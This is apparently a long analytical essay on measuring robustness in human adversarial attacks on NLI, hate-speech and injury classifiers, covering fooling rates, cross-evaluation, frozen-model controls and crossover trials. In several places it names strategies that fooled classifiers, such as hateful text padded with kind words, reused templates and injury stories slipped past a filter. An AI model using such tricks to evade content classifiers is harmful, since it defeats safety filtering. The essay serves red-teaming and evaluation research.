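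The full test set includes ANLI-E, so comparing the two understates the difference between familiar and unfamiliar writers. If the exclusive annotators wrote half of the test set, a gap of 4 points between the full set and ANLI-E would mean a gap of 8 points between the two groups of writers. The paper does not give the size of ANLI-E, which also makes it hard to judge how much of the gap is due to chance. Four points would be more than four standard errors if ANLI-E were half of the test set, but about one and a half if it were a tenth.

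Either way, most of the improvement did not depend on recognising particular writers. This doesn't make the fooling rates from different rounds comparable, because keeping people's sentences out of the training data doesn't keep their skill constant. The exclusive annotators also saw the model's answers and could learn from them, so their skill may have risen along with everyone else's. The paper does not say whether the same people filled this role in every round.

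In the first invented example, held-out attackers who had practised as much as the others would have produced the same flat fooling rate. Newcomers as skilled as the first group was at the start would have revealed the model's improvement, but a developer would need a way to know that the skill levels matched.

ANLI-E also does little to control for tricks that many annotators share. If everyone attacks Wikipedia passages by asking about dates, training on some people's date questions will also help the model with other people's. The model does improve, but only against that strategy, and the improvement may not help when attackers switch to another. The later hate-speech data also has held-out annotators, and the same limits apply there.

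Held-out attackers would be more useful for measuring a change in robustness if the study fixed the attacker population so that skill was balanced across the old and new models. The later 20-round inference study partly achieved this by keeping a frozen model under attack as a control.

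## Hate-speech detection: four rounds with a trained team

Nie and colleagues published little about who attacked in each round of Adversarial NLI. *Learning from the Worst* describes a hate-speech project with twenty trained annotators and records how the team, its instructions and its methods changed. It also reports how every version of the model scored on the attacks from every round, so the versions can be compared on identical attacks. Those scores give a different picture of the models' progress than the fooling rates do.

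### The rounds and their fooling rates

The model classified short texts as hateful or harmless, where hateful meant abusive towards people because of a characteristic such as their ethnicity, religion, gender or sexual orientation. Annotators could fool it by writing hateful text that it would label harmless, or the reverse. They worked on Dynabench, which showed them the model's answer immediately.

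The researchers used RoBERTa throughout. They trained the first target, M1, on 468,928 entries from eleven existing datasets. After each round of about 10,000 entries, they retrained it with the new data to produce the next target.

| Round | Target model | Main instructions to annotators | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M1, trained on existing datasets | Fool the model in any way you can | 54.7% |
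| 2 | M2, with round 1 data added | Try suggested strategies, then rewrite the entries | 34.3% |
| 3 | M3, with round 2 data added | Adapt real hate found online, then rewrite the entries | 27.8% |
| 4 | M4, with round 3 data added | Work from real hate again, then rewrite the entries | 27.7% |

On the log-odds scale, the rate fell by 0.84 after round 1, by 0.30 after round 2 and by almost nothing after round 3. As the researchers thought, the annotators' growing skill may have hidden some of the models' improvement, but several other things also changed.

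### What else changed

Ten annotators worked on the project for twelve weeks, and ten more joined for the last four. Seven of the original ten had labelled hate speech before. Everyone had a half-day of training, a daily meeting, feedback after each round, and a group chat where they could ask the experts questions while they worked. A trick one person discovered could therefore reach the whole team within a day. The new annotators were probably less skilled at first, so their arrival may have lowered the fooling rate while the original annotators' practice raised it.

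The strategies suggested in round 2 came from earlier research on what confuses hate-speech models. They included hateful sentences full of kind words and harmless sentences full of swearing. A first version of the paper, which covered three rounds of attack, breaks down the results by strategy. The model wrongly flagged 70% of the harmless entries in which someone outside the attacked group argued against hate, but only 5% of the 774 harmless entries written with no particular strategy. Those 774 made up about 8% of the round's original entries. If their writers had argued against hate instead, with the same 70% success, the round's fooling rate against the same model would have been about five points higher.

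Some annotators also reused sentences in round 2, changing only the targeted group. The project listed 34 priority targets, so one sentence that fooled the model could produce dozens of successes. This can raise the fooling rate, and it makes the sample look larger than it is, because all those successes depend on a single weakness. The researchers banned such templates from round 3.

In rounds 3 and 4, annotators took inspiration from real hate sites. The average original entry grew from 73 characters in round 2 to 205 in round 3, and the share of hateful entries with implied rather than explicit hate rose from 9% to 25%. Agreement on the labels fell from 0.82 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement. Experts reviewed 410 of the doubtful entries from round 3 and changed the label of 163, so a less careful check would have counted more false breaks.

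The biggest complication is that half of the entries in rounds 2 to 4 were rewrites of original entries rather than live attacks. Annotators changed each original as little as possible to flip its correct label, without seeing the model's answers. For example, they might replace an ethnic group with "the local council", which turns hate into an ordinary complaint. Round 1 had no rewrites, so its rate isn't comparable with later rates that include them.

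The final rates probably include the rewritten entries. In the first version, annotators fooled M3 with 35.8% of original entries, and M3 got about 22% of rewritten ones wrong in a small sample. The average is about 29%, close to the final figure of 27.8% for round 3. The same calculation for round 2 gives 41%, but the final figure is 34.3%, so the researchers must have changed something else too. In *Hatemoji*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) continued the project with three more rounds and counted only original entries.

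The first version gave fooling rates of 72.1%, 55.7% and 35.8% for M1, M2 and M3. The 55.7% was counted before checking, and the matching figure for M3 is 38.3%. Using that figure, the rates fell by about 16 points and then about 17, whereas the final rates fell by 20 and then 6.5. Both sets of figures come from the same people attacking the same models, but the first suggests steady progress, while the final one suggests that most of it came from the first retraining.

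### How to read a cross-evaluation table

In a cross-evaluation table, each row is a version of the model and each column is a set of attacks from one round. The table below gives scores on the project's development sets, which the researchers held back from training and used to choose between models. Each score is an average over five training runs.

| Model | Round 1 attacks | Round 2 attacks | Round 3 attacks | Round 4 attacks |
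|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 41.4 | 61.1 | 58.2 | 55.5 |
| M2 | 95.4 | 68.9 | 66.5 | 63.2 |
| M3 | 94.6 | 85.0 | 76.8 | 74.4 |
| M4 | 94.9 | 85.3 | 77.5 | 76.4 |

The scores are macro F1, a measure that penalises a model for favouring one label. For each label, precision is the share of the model's uses of the label that are correct, and recall is the share of entries that should have the label that the model gives it to. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, and macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for "hateful" and "not hateful". If half of the entries are hateful and a model labels every entry "hateful", it is right 50% of the time, but its F1 is 67 for "hateful" and 0 for "not hateful", so its macro F1 is 33.

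The diagonal from top left to bottom right pairs each model with the round that attacked it. M3's fooling rate of 27.8%, for example, means that it was right 72.2% of the time, and its score on round 3 is 76.8. All four diagonal scores are within five points of what the fooling rates imply, so a developer who already has those rates learns little from the diagonal alone.

Each column compares models on identical attacks, so changes in the attackers can't explain why M2 scores higher than M1 on round 4. Each row follows one model across rounds. M1's score falls from 61.1 on round 2 to 55.5 on round 4, but this doesn't establish that the annotators became more skilled, because by then they were writing against other models and drawing on different material. To measure the change in skill, the researchers would have needed annotators to keep attacking M1 as an anchor model.

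Two biases affect comparisons within a column. One is selection against the target model. Two equally robust models might each be wrong on 30% of a broad range of attacks but have different weaknesses. Attackers who see only the first model's answers will learn what it gets wrong and write more of that. On their attacks, the first model might be wrong half the time and the second still only 30% of the time, so the first looks much worse. The bias is milder here than in Adversarial NLI, whose test sets contained only successful attacks, because the hate-speech sets also include failed ones.

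The other bias is training overlap. M2 scores 54 points higher than M1 on round 1, but M2 had trained on other entries from that round, many of which presumably used the same tricks. The round's attackers had also targeted M1 rather than M2. Both biases favour M2, so the 54-point gap is very weak evidence of how well it would handle a new attack.

The fairest comparison uses a round after both models' own rounds, since neither model trained on it or was its target. M1 and M2 can be compared on rounds 3 and 4, and M2 and M3 on round 4. No later round exists for M3 and M4.

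Some selection bias remains even in these columns. Annotators wrote the round 3 attacks against M3, whose training data included all of M2's. M2 therefore probably shares more of M3's weaknesses than M1 does, and round 3 may make M2 look worse than it is. By the same logic, round 4 is somewhat biased against M3.

### Familiar and unfamiliar annotators

The researchers also built test sets and, for the same purpose as ANLI-E, drew about half of each from annotators who wrote nothing in the training or development sets. The development sets contain only text from annotators who also contributed training data. The following comparison is an interpretation of the published scores, not a finding the researchers reported.

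| Attacks | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 3, development set | 58.2 | 66.5 | (target) |
| Round 3, test set | 66.1 | 62.9 | (target) |
| Round 4, development set | 55.5 | 63.2 | 74.4 |
| Round 4, test set | 60.9 | 60.9 | 74.8 |

Between M1 and M2, the fooling rate fell by 20 points, the largest drop in the project. M2 beat M1 by about eight points on both development sets, but it scored three points lower than M1 on the round 3 test set and no higher on the round 4 test set. Between M2 and M3, the fooling rate fell by only 6.5 points, yet the score on the round 4 test set rose by 14 points.

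Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the first retraining mostly taught the model how a few people write, while the second taught it something that also worked on people whose writing it hadn't been trained on. Anyone relying on the fooling rate would have wrongly given the first retraining most of the credit. Selection against later models doesn't explain the difference between the development and test results, because the attackers who wrote both sets were trying to fool the same model.

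There is good reason to be cautious, though. If half of the test set came from familiar annotators and M2 gained eight points on their entries, it must have lost roughly 15 points on the unfamiliar half in round 3 and eight in round 4 (roughly, because macro F1 scores don't average exactly). Learning one group's habits would explain why M2 failed to improve on other people's writing, but not so easily why it became much worse.

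M1's scores are also suspicious. M1 had not trained on any of the annotators' text, yet it scored eight points higher on the test set than on the development set in round 3, and five points higher in round 4. The equivalent model in Adversarial NLI did about equally well on both of its sets. The hate-speech test and development sets therefore differ in some way unrelated to which annotators a model had learned from.

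A different mix of original and rewritten entries could be responsible. For example, a hateful sentence may use kind words to mislead the model, and M1 wrongly labels it harmless because of those words. The rewritten version is harmless but keeps most of the kind words, so M1 labels it correctly for the same poor reason. If retraining then makes the model treat kind words about minorities as a sign of hate, it will label both versions hateful. Its score will rise on the original and fall on the rewritten version, even though it still can't tell them apart.

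The first version of the paper reported separate scores for the two kinds of entry on an earlier round 3 development set. The scores appear to be plain accuracy, so a model that gave the same answer to both members of every pair would average exactly 50.

| Model | Original entries | Rewritten entries | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same data as M1 | 54.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 |
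| M2 | 71.5 | 60.5 | 66.0 |
| M3 | 70.0 | 78.2 | 74.1 |

M2 gained 17 points on original entries and lost nine on rewritten ones. A test set with more rewritten entries than the development set would therefore favour M1 and hide M2's progress, whoever wrote it. In this early version, the original entries came from the first ten annotators and at least some of the rewritten ones came from the new recruits, so the scores can't separate the effects of unfamiliar annotators and rewriting.

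The improvement from M2 to M3 seems more reliable. It appears on both the development and test sets for round 4, and it is large even though round 4 was probably somewhat biased against M3. But the separate scores for original and rewritten entries suggest that the improvement came largely from learning to handle rewritten entries, which the researchers first added to the training data for M3. On the original entries from round 3, M3 scored slightly lower than M2. Annotators had written those entries to fool M3, which biases the comparison against it, so M3 may well have been better at resisting live attacks too.

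Another weakness is that each round had only one to four held-out annotators. If M2's gain over M1 varied from person to person with a standard deviation of ten points, the average gain would have a standard error of five points with four annotators and ten with one. The published margins don't include this uncertainty because they reflect only differences between training runs. Some annotators in the later development sets may also have been unfamiliar to M2, since they may have been recent recruits it had never learned from.

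A new analysis of the data released with *Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) could settle part of this. The data lists each entry's round, its place in the training, development or test set, an anonymous code for its author, and whether it was original or rewritten. It also links each rewritten entry to its original. A researcher could retrain M1, M2 and M3 from the published recipe, score familiar and unfamiliar people separately on each kind of entry, and check whether one person accounts for most of the difference. The listed columns don't include whether an entry fooled its target, so recalculating the fooling rates would also require running the target models again.

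### The flat last step

The fooling rate was 27.8% for M3 and 27.7% for M4. The cross-evaluation table suggests that M4 improved little on M3, although a fooling rate can stay flat even when a model really improves, as in the first invented example.

On the development sets, M4 beat M3 by 0.4 points on round 1, 0.3 on round 2, 0.8 on round 3 and 2.0 on round 4. The round 3 result is the most informative because M4 had trained on attacks from that round, which the same people had written against M3, so both biases should have favored M4. In the equivalent comparisons, M2 had gained 54 points over M1, and M3 had gained 16 over M2.

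A simple explanation is that M4 was trained on almost the same data as M3. To keep the much larger existing data from outweighing the new attacks, the researchers had included five copies of the round 1 training data in M2's mix and added 100 copies of the round 2 data for M3. For M4, they added only one copy of the round 3 data to M3's mix, about 8,000 entries in a training set of roughly 1.3 million, or 0.6%. They chose the number of copies by checking which mix did best on the latest development set, so extra copies presumably didn't help.

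M4's two-point lead on round 4 could be real, and it may understate the improvement because annotators wrote that round against M4. If the scores are treated as accuracy, two points correspond to about 0.1 on the log-odds scale. The attackers would have needed to improve by only that much to keep the fooling rate steady, which is easy to believe after a few more weeks of practice. The published figures don't show whether the model and the team both improved slightly or both stayed much the same, but they make a large hidden improvement in the model unlikely, at least against the kinds of attack the team had used.

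A fifth round of the same kind would have given a fairer comparison of M3 and M4, but the next rounds focused on emoji. Kirk and colleagues asked ten trained annotators to attack with text containing at least one emoji. They began with a different type of model, DeBERTa, trained on all the earlier data, which contained few emoji. The fooling rate fell by 24 points between their first and second rounds, after they had retrained on the first batch of emoji attacks. Filling such an obvious gap in the training data should lower the fooling rate quickly, so this fall can't be compared with the flat step before it.

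### A German project with a new method in every round

Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, varied how their annotators worked. Seven people with some knowledge of computational linguistics each spent 30 hours attacking a German hate-speech model. In round 1 they wrote whatever they liked. They then checked machine translations of attacks from the English project, and after that newspaper sentences that the model had flagged as hateful. In round 4 two more people joined, and the annotators rewrote difficult entries to flip the label.

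Annotators also wrote new attacks directly against the model in three of the rounds, and fooled it with 41.3% of them in round 1, 34.5% in round 2 and 31.3% in round 4. The last two rates come from only 138 and 160 entries. The drop from round 1 to round 4 is about two and a half times its standard error if the entries are independent, but the drop from round 2 to round 4 could easily be due to chance. Rewritten entries fooled the round 4 model 37.8% of the time. Annotators had started from entries that the model got wrong or was unsure about, which may be why this rate was higher than the rate for new attacks.

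The fooling rate for the newspaper sentences depends heavily on which sentences are counted. The researchers ran a million sentences through the model, and it flagged 8,056 of them, or 0.8%. Annotators checked 3,227 of the flagged sentences and found that only 48 were hateful. The fooling rate is close to 100% among the checked sentences, because the researchers had picked them for fooling the model, but below 1% among all the sentences.

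Goldzycher and colleagues split their data at random and held out no annotators, so a model could have scored higher on their test set by learning how the nine annotators write. But they also tested on HateCheck, an outside set of short, systematic test cases that one of them had helped create for an earlier project. Training on all four rounds raised the model's macro F1 by 18 to 20 points on both test sets, so recognising particular annotators can't account for much of the gain.

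HateCheck also showed losses that an overall score can hide. Before this training, the model recognised 94% of direct threats. Adding 800 newspaper examples, nearly all of them harmless, lowered that rate by 27 percentage points, and adding 800 examples from round 4 lowered it by 38. Adding 800 examples drawn from all four rounds lowered it by only seven, and with the full dataset the model recognised as many threats as before.

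## Twenty rounds with a frozen model as the control

Wallace and colleagues studied natural language inference, the task in Adversarial NLI, and used an anchor model, which the hate-speech project lacked. One group of crowdworkers attacked a model that the researchers retrained after every round, a second attacked the original version throughout, and a third wrote sentences with no model to attack.

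### Three groups and ten passages

Each group, or arm, wrote 550 examples in each of 20 rounds, or 11,000 per arm. The starting model was RoBERTa trained on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER, the same ordinary inference data that Nie and colleagues used.

| Arm | Target model | Workers | Mean examples per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | None | 115 | 96 |
| Frozen | The starting model in every round | 104 | 106 |
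| Retrained | The starting model in round 1, then a new version each round | 121 | 91 |

The three arms shared no workers and ran at the same time of day, which makes the groups more alike because people looking for online work in the morning may differ from those looking in the evening. These precautions are weaker than the random assignment in the synthetic-data trial, so one arm may still have had better attackers than another. The frozen and retrained arms faced the same model in round 1, so any gap between their fooling rates in that round must come from the attackers or from chance.

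All three arms used the same ten passages in every round. In the talk *Rethinking Benchmarking in AI*, Kiela (2022) explained that using so few passages made 20 rounds affordable and gave some hope that the model would eventually stop making new mistakes. It also let the researchers cover a wide range of language in a test set. Fixed passages also make robustness easier to measure, because they rule out changes of source text like the one that affected the fooling rate in the third round of Adversarial NLI.

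The disadvantage is that the model could learn a lot about those passages. By round 20, the retrained arm had produced 10,450 examples in earlier rounds, about a thousand per passage. A fall in its fooling rate could therefore be a real improvement that applies only to those ten passages.

### What the frozen arm measures

The frozen model's fooling rate stayed roughly constant over the 20 rounds, while the retrained model's rate fell. Wallace and colleagues attributed the fluctuations in the frozen model's rate to differences between workers.

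That explanation is plausible, because a round of 550 examples may depend on only a few people. The frozen arm had 104 workers over 20 rounds, so an average round had at least five, and more if some workers took part in several rounds. Suppose a round has ten workers who write 55 examples each, their average fooling rate is 30%, and individuals' rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The standard error is then about five points for the round's fooling rate and about seven points for the difference between two rounds with different workers. With 550 independent attempts by identical attackers, the standard error for a round would be only two points.

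The same noise could hide a slow change in the attackers. If each round had a fresh set of ten workers, a straight line fitted to all 20 rounds would estimate the total change in their success rate with a standard error of nearly four percentage points. A rise from 30% to 37% would be less than two standard errors, so it could easily look like a constant rate with some scatter. On the log-odds scale, that rise is a gain in skill of about 0.3, more than the fall on Wikipedia passages between the last two rounds of Adversarial NLI. A "roughly constant" rate therefore rules out a large change in the attackers' overall success, but probably not a modest one.

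### Subtracting one change from the other

The frozen arm supplies the information that an ordinary sequence of rounds lacks. The frozen model's resistance doesn't change, so the formula from the first section gives these changes in log-odds:

change in the frozen arm = change in skill there

change in the retrained arm = change in skill there − change in resistance

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves the difference between the two changes in skill, minus the change in resistance. If skill changed equally in both arms, only the change in resistance remains. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences and use it, for example, to estimate the effect of a law that one region adopts and its neighbour does not.

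The fooling rates in this example are invented:

| Arm | Round 1 | Round 20 | Change in percentage points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 30% | 18% | −12 | −0.67 |
| Frozen | 32% | 36% | +4 | +0.18 |
| Retrained minus frozen | | | −16 | −0.85 |

The better estimate of the rise in resistance is 0.85, rather than the 0.67 suggested by the retrained arm alone, because the frozen arm's attackers became more successful against an unchanged model. By round 20, the retrained arm's attackers fooled the retrained model 18% of the time, but they would have fooled the original model about 34% of the time.

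The calculation also removes any constant difference in attacker skill between the arms. In the example, the frozen arm starts two points higher against the same model, which suggests its attackers are slightly better, but this doesn't affect the result as long as their advantage stays the same.

Log-odds are safer than percentage points for comparing arms whose attack success rates start far apart. If attacker skill rises by 0.4 log-odds in both arms and neither model changes, one rate might go from 40% to 50% and the other from 20% to 27%. The second model would then appear to have improved by about three percentage points relative to the first. The choice of scale matters less in this study, since both arms began with the same model and should have had similar starting rates.

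If each of the four rates has a standard error of five points, their errors combine to give the invented result of −16 a standard error of about ten, so chance could explain it. Averaging the first five rounds and the last five rounds would cut the standard error to about 4.5 points if every round had different workers. The reduction would be smaller if the same people kept returning. Averaging would also somewhat understate the improvement, because the researchers had already retrained the model four times by round 5.

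In the actual study, the frozen model's rate barely changed, so there is little to subtract from the fall in the retrained arm. That fall is therefore close to the best estimate of how much the model improved against these attackers, provided the two groups of attackers changed in the same way.

### Did both groups of attackers change equally?

Wallace and colleagues found that workers' sentences grew more complex over the rounds only in the arm where the model was retrained. A trick that fools a frozen model keeps working, while attackers facing the retrained model may have to keep searching for new ones.

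If the search made attackers in the retrained arm more inventive, their skill rose by more than skill in the frozen arm, and difference-in-differences understates the model's improvement. But people also learn from success, and attackers in the retrained arm had less of it as the rounds went on. If they learned more slowly or lost interest, the calculation overstates the improvement. More complex sentences fit the first possibility better, although a complex sentence isn't necessarily a better attack.

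In the invented example, a difference in learning between the arms would have to be large to explain the whole result. The retrained arm's attackers would have had to fall behind the others by 0.85 in log-odds, about half the advantage that the best question-writing assistants gave in Bartolo and colleagues' study. Smaller differences could still change the size of the estimate, and they cannot be detected from the frozen arm's fooling rate.

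The flat rate in the frozen arm is also a little surprising, since attackers in other projects got better with practice. A single annotator's success rate rose over four sessions in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, and the trained team in *Learning from the Worst* entered increasingly difficult content. But those people stayed with their projects. Workers in the frozen arm averaged about 106 examples each, less than a fifth of one round's total, so the group must have changed a good deal over 20 rounds.

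Worker turnover can hide learning completely. Suppose every worker stays for three rounds and fools the frozen model on 20% of attempts in their first round, 30% in their second and 40% in their third. If each round has equal numbers of workers at each of these stages, the group's fooling rate stays at 30%, even though each worker's rate doubles before they leave.

This doesn't bias difference-in-differences if turnover is the same in both arms. But suppose workers in the retrained arm leave after two rounds because they find the task frustrating. Their success rate against the original model would average 25% instead of 30%, and the calculation would wrongly attribute the five-point difference to retraining. The study paid bonuses, and any bonus that depends on fooling the model becomes harder to earn as the model improves, which gives workers in that arm a reason to leave.

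The worker counts suggest that the difference in turnover was small. The retrained arm had 17 more workers than the frozen arm, so each wrote about 15 fewer examples on average. If everyone in an arm wrote the same number, workers in the retrained arm had, on average, written seven or eight fewer examples before each new one, which is unlikely to matter much. But Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) noted in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* that a few workers often write most of a crowdsourced dataset. If that happened in this study, losing one or two prolific attackers could shift an arm's fooling rate even though the total number of workers hardly changed.

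The sentences themselves could provide other evidence. A public copy of the data on Hugging Face, *dadc-limit-nli*, has a file for each arm, organised by round. A researcher could rebuild the original RoBERTa model and score it on sentences from the retrained arm. If it made more mistakes on later rounds, the attackers in that arm had probably learned things that also work against the original. A flat or falling error rate would be harder to interpret, because those attackers wrote their later sentences to fool retrained models.

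The arm with no model could serve as a second control. The original model's error rate on that arm's sentences would show how much workers' writing changes through practice and turnover without feedback from a model. If the fooling rate rose in the frozen arm and this error rate did not rise similarly, that would suggest workers in the frozen arm were learning about the model in particular.

A more direct test would have each group unknowingly make some of its attacks on the other group's model. The researchers could then measure how well the retrained arm's attackers do against the original model in round 20, instead of assuming that those attackers had changed as much as the frozen arm's.

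The assumption also limits how far the flat line applies to other developers. A company that uses the same small team of experts for months has much less turnover than this crowd had, so its attackers will probably improve against a frozen model. The company would need to run its own frozen arm, because using this study's result would mean assuming that its team doesn't learn.

### A test written without a model

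The fooling rate may also have fallen because the retrained model learned its attackers' habits. It trained on their sentences, and some of those attackers came back to attack later versions. Even a perfect control for changes in the attackers would not rule this out. Geva, Goldberg and Berant found that models could recognise the most productive annotators in three language datasets, and often did worse on text by people who had not contributed to the training data. The frozen model never trained on its attackers' work, so the frozen arm doesn't measure the size of this effect.

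Wallace and colleagues therefore also tested models on sentences written by people outside the three arms. Experts wrote 1,000 examples covering many kinds of inference, with no model in the loop, and the researchers removed 21. People got 93.2% of the remaining 979 right, while the best model got 84.4%. A model trained on data from the arm with the retrained model made 26% fewer errors than one trained on data from the arm with no model.

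If the best model is also the one behind the 26% figure, it made about 153 errors and the model trained on non-adversarial data made about 206. Their accuracies would then be 84.4% and roughly 79%, a difference of 5.5 percentage points. That is about three standard errors if we treat the two models' scores as independent samples, so chance in the choice of test sentences probably doesn't explain the difference. The improvement would close a little over a third of the gap between the weaker model and people.

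Training on particular crowdworkers' writing can't explain this result, because the experts wrote none of the training data. Selecting examples that fool a target model can't explain it either, because the experts wrote without one. In a keynote at *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection (DADC)* (2022), the linguist and machine-learning researcher Samuel Bowman argued that adversarial collection suits live, head-to-head comparisons of models but not static benchmarks. The study follows that division by having people attack both models live and using a fixed test written without a model.

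The 26% figure compares two models trained on the same number of examples, one on attacks against a changing model and the other on non-adversarial examples. It doesn't measure how much the retrained model improved between rounds 1 and 20. The model trained on non-adversarial examples may also have improved on the starting model, and if so, the retrained model's total gain was larger. The figure is good evidence that attacks on a changing model made better training data than ordinary writing did. Wallace and colleagues found that those attacks were more varied in their words and grammar and contained fewer accidental clues to the right answer.

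The improvement also seems to have been narrow. Training on the retrained arm's data didn't improve scores on MNLI or on HANS, a test designed to catch models that assume two sentences agree because they share many words. The experts wrote their test about the same ten passages the model had trained on, so higher scores could reflect knowledge of those passages as well as better reasoning. That knowledge could also explain some of the fall in the fooling rate, and subtracting the frozen arm's rate doesn't remove its effect.

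The expert test measures accuracy on a fixed set of sentences, while an attacker can look for a model's weak points and return to them. Suppose one model gets 84% of every kind of sentence right, and another gets 30% right on a kind that makes up a tenth of the test and 90% right on the rest. Both score 84% overall. An attacker who discovers the second model's weakness can fool it 70% of the time, but can fool the first model only 16% of the time with any kind of sentence.

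## The injury classifier: rotating the same attackers through every model

In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had the same contractors attack four models during the same two weeks. It therefore didn't need to assume, as Wallace and colleagues had to, that two separate groups of attackers changed in the same way.

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used injuries in fan fiction as a stand-in for the disasters that a future AI system must never cause. A language model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth, and a second model, the classifier, had to reject the fourth if anyone was injured in it. Anything at least as bad as a cut or a bruise counted as an injury, including illness and death. To break the classifier, an attacker needed a short story that it accepted even though someone was injured in the last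 sentence.

### Four classifiers that differed in their training data

The researchers trained the baseline classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, each made up of three sentences of story and a fourth that continued them. They then trained three more classifiers, adding examples of one more kind of attack each time. To keep the amount of data the same, they removed an equal number of ordinary snippets.

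| Classifier | Snippets added to the training data | Harmless snippets rejected | Injuries missed, out of 2,447 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 25.5% | 2 |
| Manual | 1,492 that contractors wrote by hand | 27.0% | 3 |
| Paraphrase | 12,514 machine paraphrases of handwritten attacks | 27.8% | 2 |
| Final | 4,904 that contractors wrote with an editing tool | 24.5% | 2 |

The last two columns come from a test on 100,033 ordinary snippets. They matter because a classifier that rejected every sentence would be impossible to fool but useless. Ziegler and colleagues therefore made each classifier's cut-off as strict as they could while human raters still found the accepted sentences almost as good as unfiltered ones. At the resulting cut-offs, each classifier accepted a sentence only if the estimated probability of an injury was below about 0.2%. The final classifier rejected slightly fewer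 harmless snippets than the baseline did, so a general tendency to reject sentences can't explain why it was harder to fool.

### A new classifier every day

Contractors started with a snippet that contained an injury and edited it until the classifier accepted it, while keeping the injury in the text. Their tool showed the classifier's score as they typed, highlighted the words that affected the score most, and offered replacement words ranked by how much each would lower it.

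The researchers put the four classifiers in a random order for each contractor and moved the contractor to the next one each working day. They collected data for 14 days, which gave every contractor at least three days on every classifier. Two other contractors checked each apparent break, and a third settled disagreements.

Medical researchers call this design a crossover trial, because each patient receives every treatment in turn. It removes the chance differences between groups of attackers that remained in the synthetic-data trial. With rotation, a talented contractor breaks all four classifiers faster, so the comparison between them hardly changes.

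Contractors also didn't know which classifier they were facing. Someone who knew they had the newest version might try harder or give up sooner. The true cut-offs differed slightly, which could have revealed which classifier was in use, so the researchers rescaled the scores to make the target always appear as 5%. A contractor who struggled all day could still guess that the day's classifier was hard to beat, but blinding kept them from starting with expectations about it.

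### Time per break

The researchers scored each classifier by dividing the total time contractors spent attacking it by the number of confirmed breaks. Contractors clocked themselves in and out, and the software clocked them out automatically after five minutes of inactivity. The score is a fixed-budget measure because every classifier received about the same amount of working time.

A fooling rate would have been awkward here because it's unclear what counts as one attempt. In one attack the researchers recorded in detail, a contractor worked on a single snippet for 23 minutes, alternating between suggested words and their own edits. The score fell from 67% to 0.2%, but rose twice along the way. That could count as one successful attempt or as many failures followed by a success, and the fooling rate would depend on which description the researchers chose. Time per break doesn't depend on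 that choice, and it remains usable when breaks become rare, as in programmes that attack deployed models and report hours to a break.

Ziegler and colleagues considered giving every classifier an equal number of snippets instead of equal time. They decided against it because contractors might differ in which classifiers they were good at attacking, and this could bias the result.

Suppose one contractor needs 10 minutes per break against classifier X and another needs 40, while both need 20 against classifier Y. If each contractor spends 400 minutes on each classifier, together they break X 50 times and Y 40 times. That averages 16 minutes per break for X and 20 for Y, so Y looks more robust. If each contractor instead has to break each classifier ten times, X takes 500 minutes in total and Y takes 400, or 25 minutes per break for X and 20 for Y. X now looks more robust because the slower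 contractor spent four times as long on it as the faster one.

Both answers are arithmetically correct, but they measure different things. Equal time measures how many breaks to expect from a fixed budget, which is usually what a developer wants to know. It also gives more weight to the attackers who are best at breaking each model, whom a developer has most reason to worry about.

### A doubling, with and without the tool

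Breaking the final classifier took about twice as long as breaking the baseline. The ratio was similar in a smaller experiment where contractors attacked the two classifiers without the editing tool. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Tool | Baseline classifier | Final classifier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) | 2.0 |
| Without | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) | 2.2 (1.5 to 3.5) |

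The manual and paraphrase classifiers fell in between, with each addition to the training data making breaks slower to find.

The intervals for the tool imply a range of roughly 1.8 to 2.3 for the first ratio, but this is probably too narrow because the researchers resampled individual attempts as if each came from a different person. Rotation removes differences in overall skill from the ratio, but contractors may still differ in how much the extra training slowed them down. If there were ten contractors and their individual ratios typically varied by about a third, the range would widen to about 1.6 to 2.5. Even then, it would be hard to attribute the whole difference to chance.

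An earlier version of the paper shows how results from a single attacker can mislead. One contractor found a break every 20 minutes with the tool but only one in 3.5 hours without it, and the researchers reported that the tool had made attacks ten times as fast. In the later comparison, which used more contractors, the tool made them only about 1.5 times as fast against the baseline and 1.7 times as fast against the final classifier. The two results don't conflict, because a single break in 3.5 hours is compatible with a true average of anywhere from about 40 minutes to several days per break.

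### What a sequence of rounds would have shown

Redwood could have tested the classifiers in the order it built them, which is how most developers compare versions. Suppose contractors had attacked the baseline first and become 1.5 times as fast by the time they reached the final classifier. They would have needed about 17 minutes per break instead of 26. The researchers would have measured a rise from 13 minutes to 17, a gain of a third, even though the classifier had become twice as hard to break. If contractors had become twice as fast, the researchers would have measured no gain.

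Rotation doesn't stop contractors from learning, but it spreads the effect evenly across the models. They might have needed 16 minutes per break on the baseline in the first week and 11 in the second, while their time on the final classifier fell from 32 minutes to 22. Over the two weeks, the averages would still be 13 and 26.

An improvement of that size is realistic. When contractors began using the tool to write attacks for the training data, checkers labelled only 40% of their submissions as definite injuries. By the end of the collection, the share was 70%. If contractors kept submitting at the same pace, that increase alone would make them 1.75 times as fast at producing confirmed breaks. The researchers had been showing contractors how checkers labelled their work, which probably helped. The share rose even though the researchers had switched to a stronger target partway through, and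 contractors tended to submit more ambiguous injuries against stronger targets.

Surge AI, which supplied contractors for the project, also described its team as learning. Euphemisms and double negatives failed at first. The team then found tricks that worked and looked for variations on them. One trick was a story in which someone must press a button to avoid being crushed but doesn't press it in time. According to Surge AI's *How would a language model save Princess Peach?*, the live scores let people learn which strategies worked. Both accounts come from a company describing its own service, but they fit the rise in confirmed injuries.

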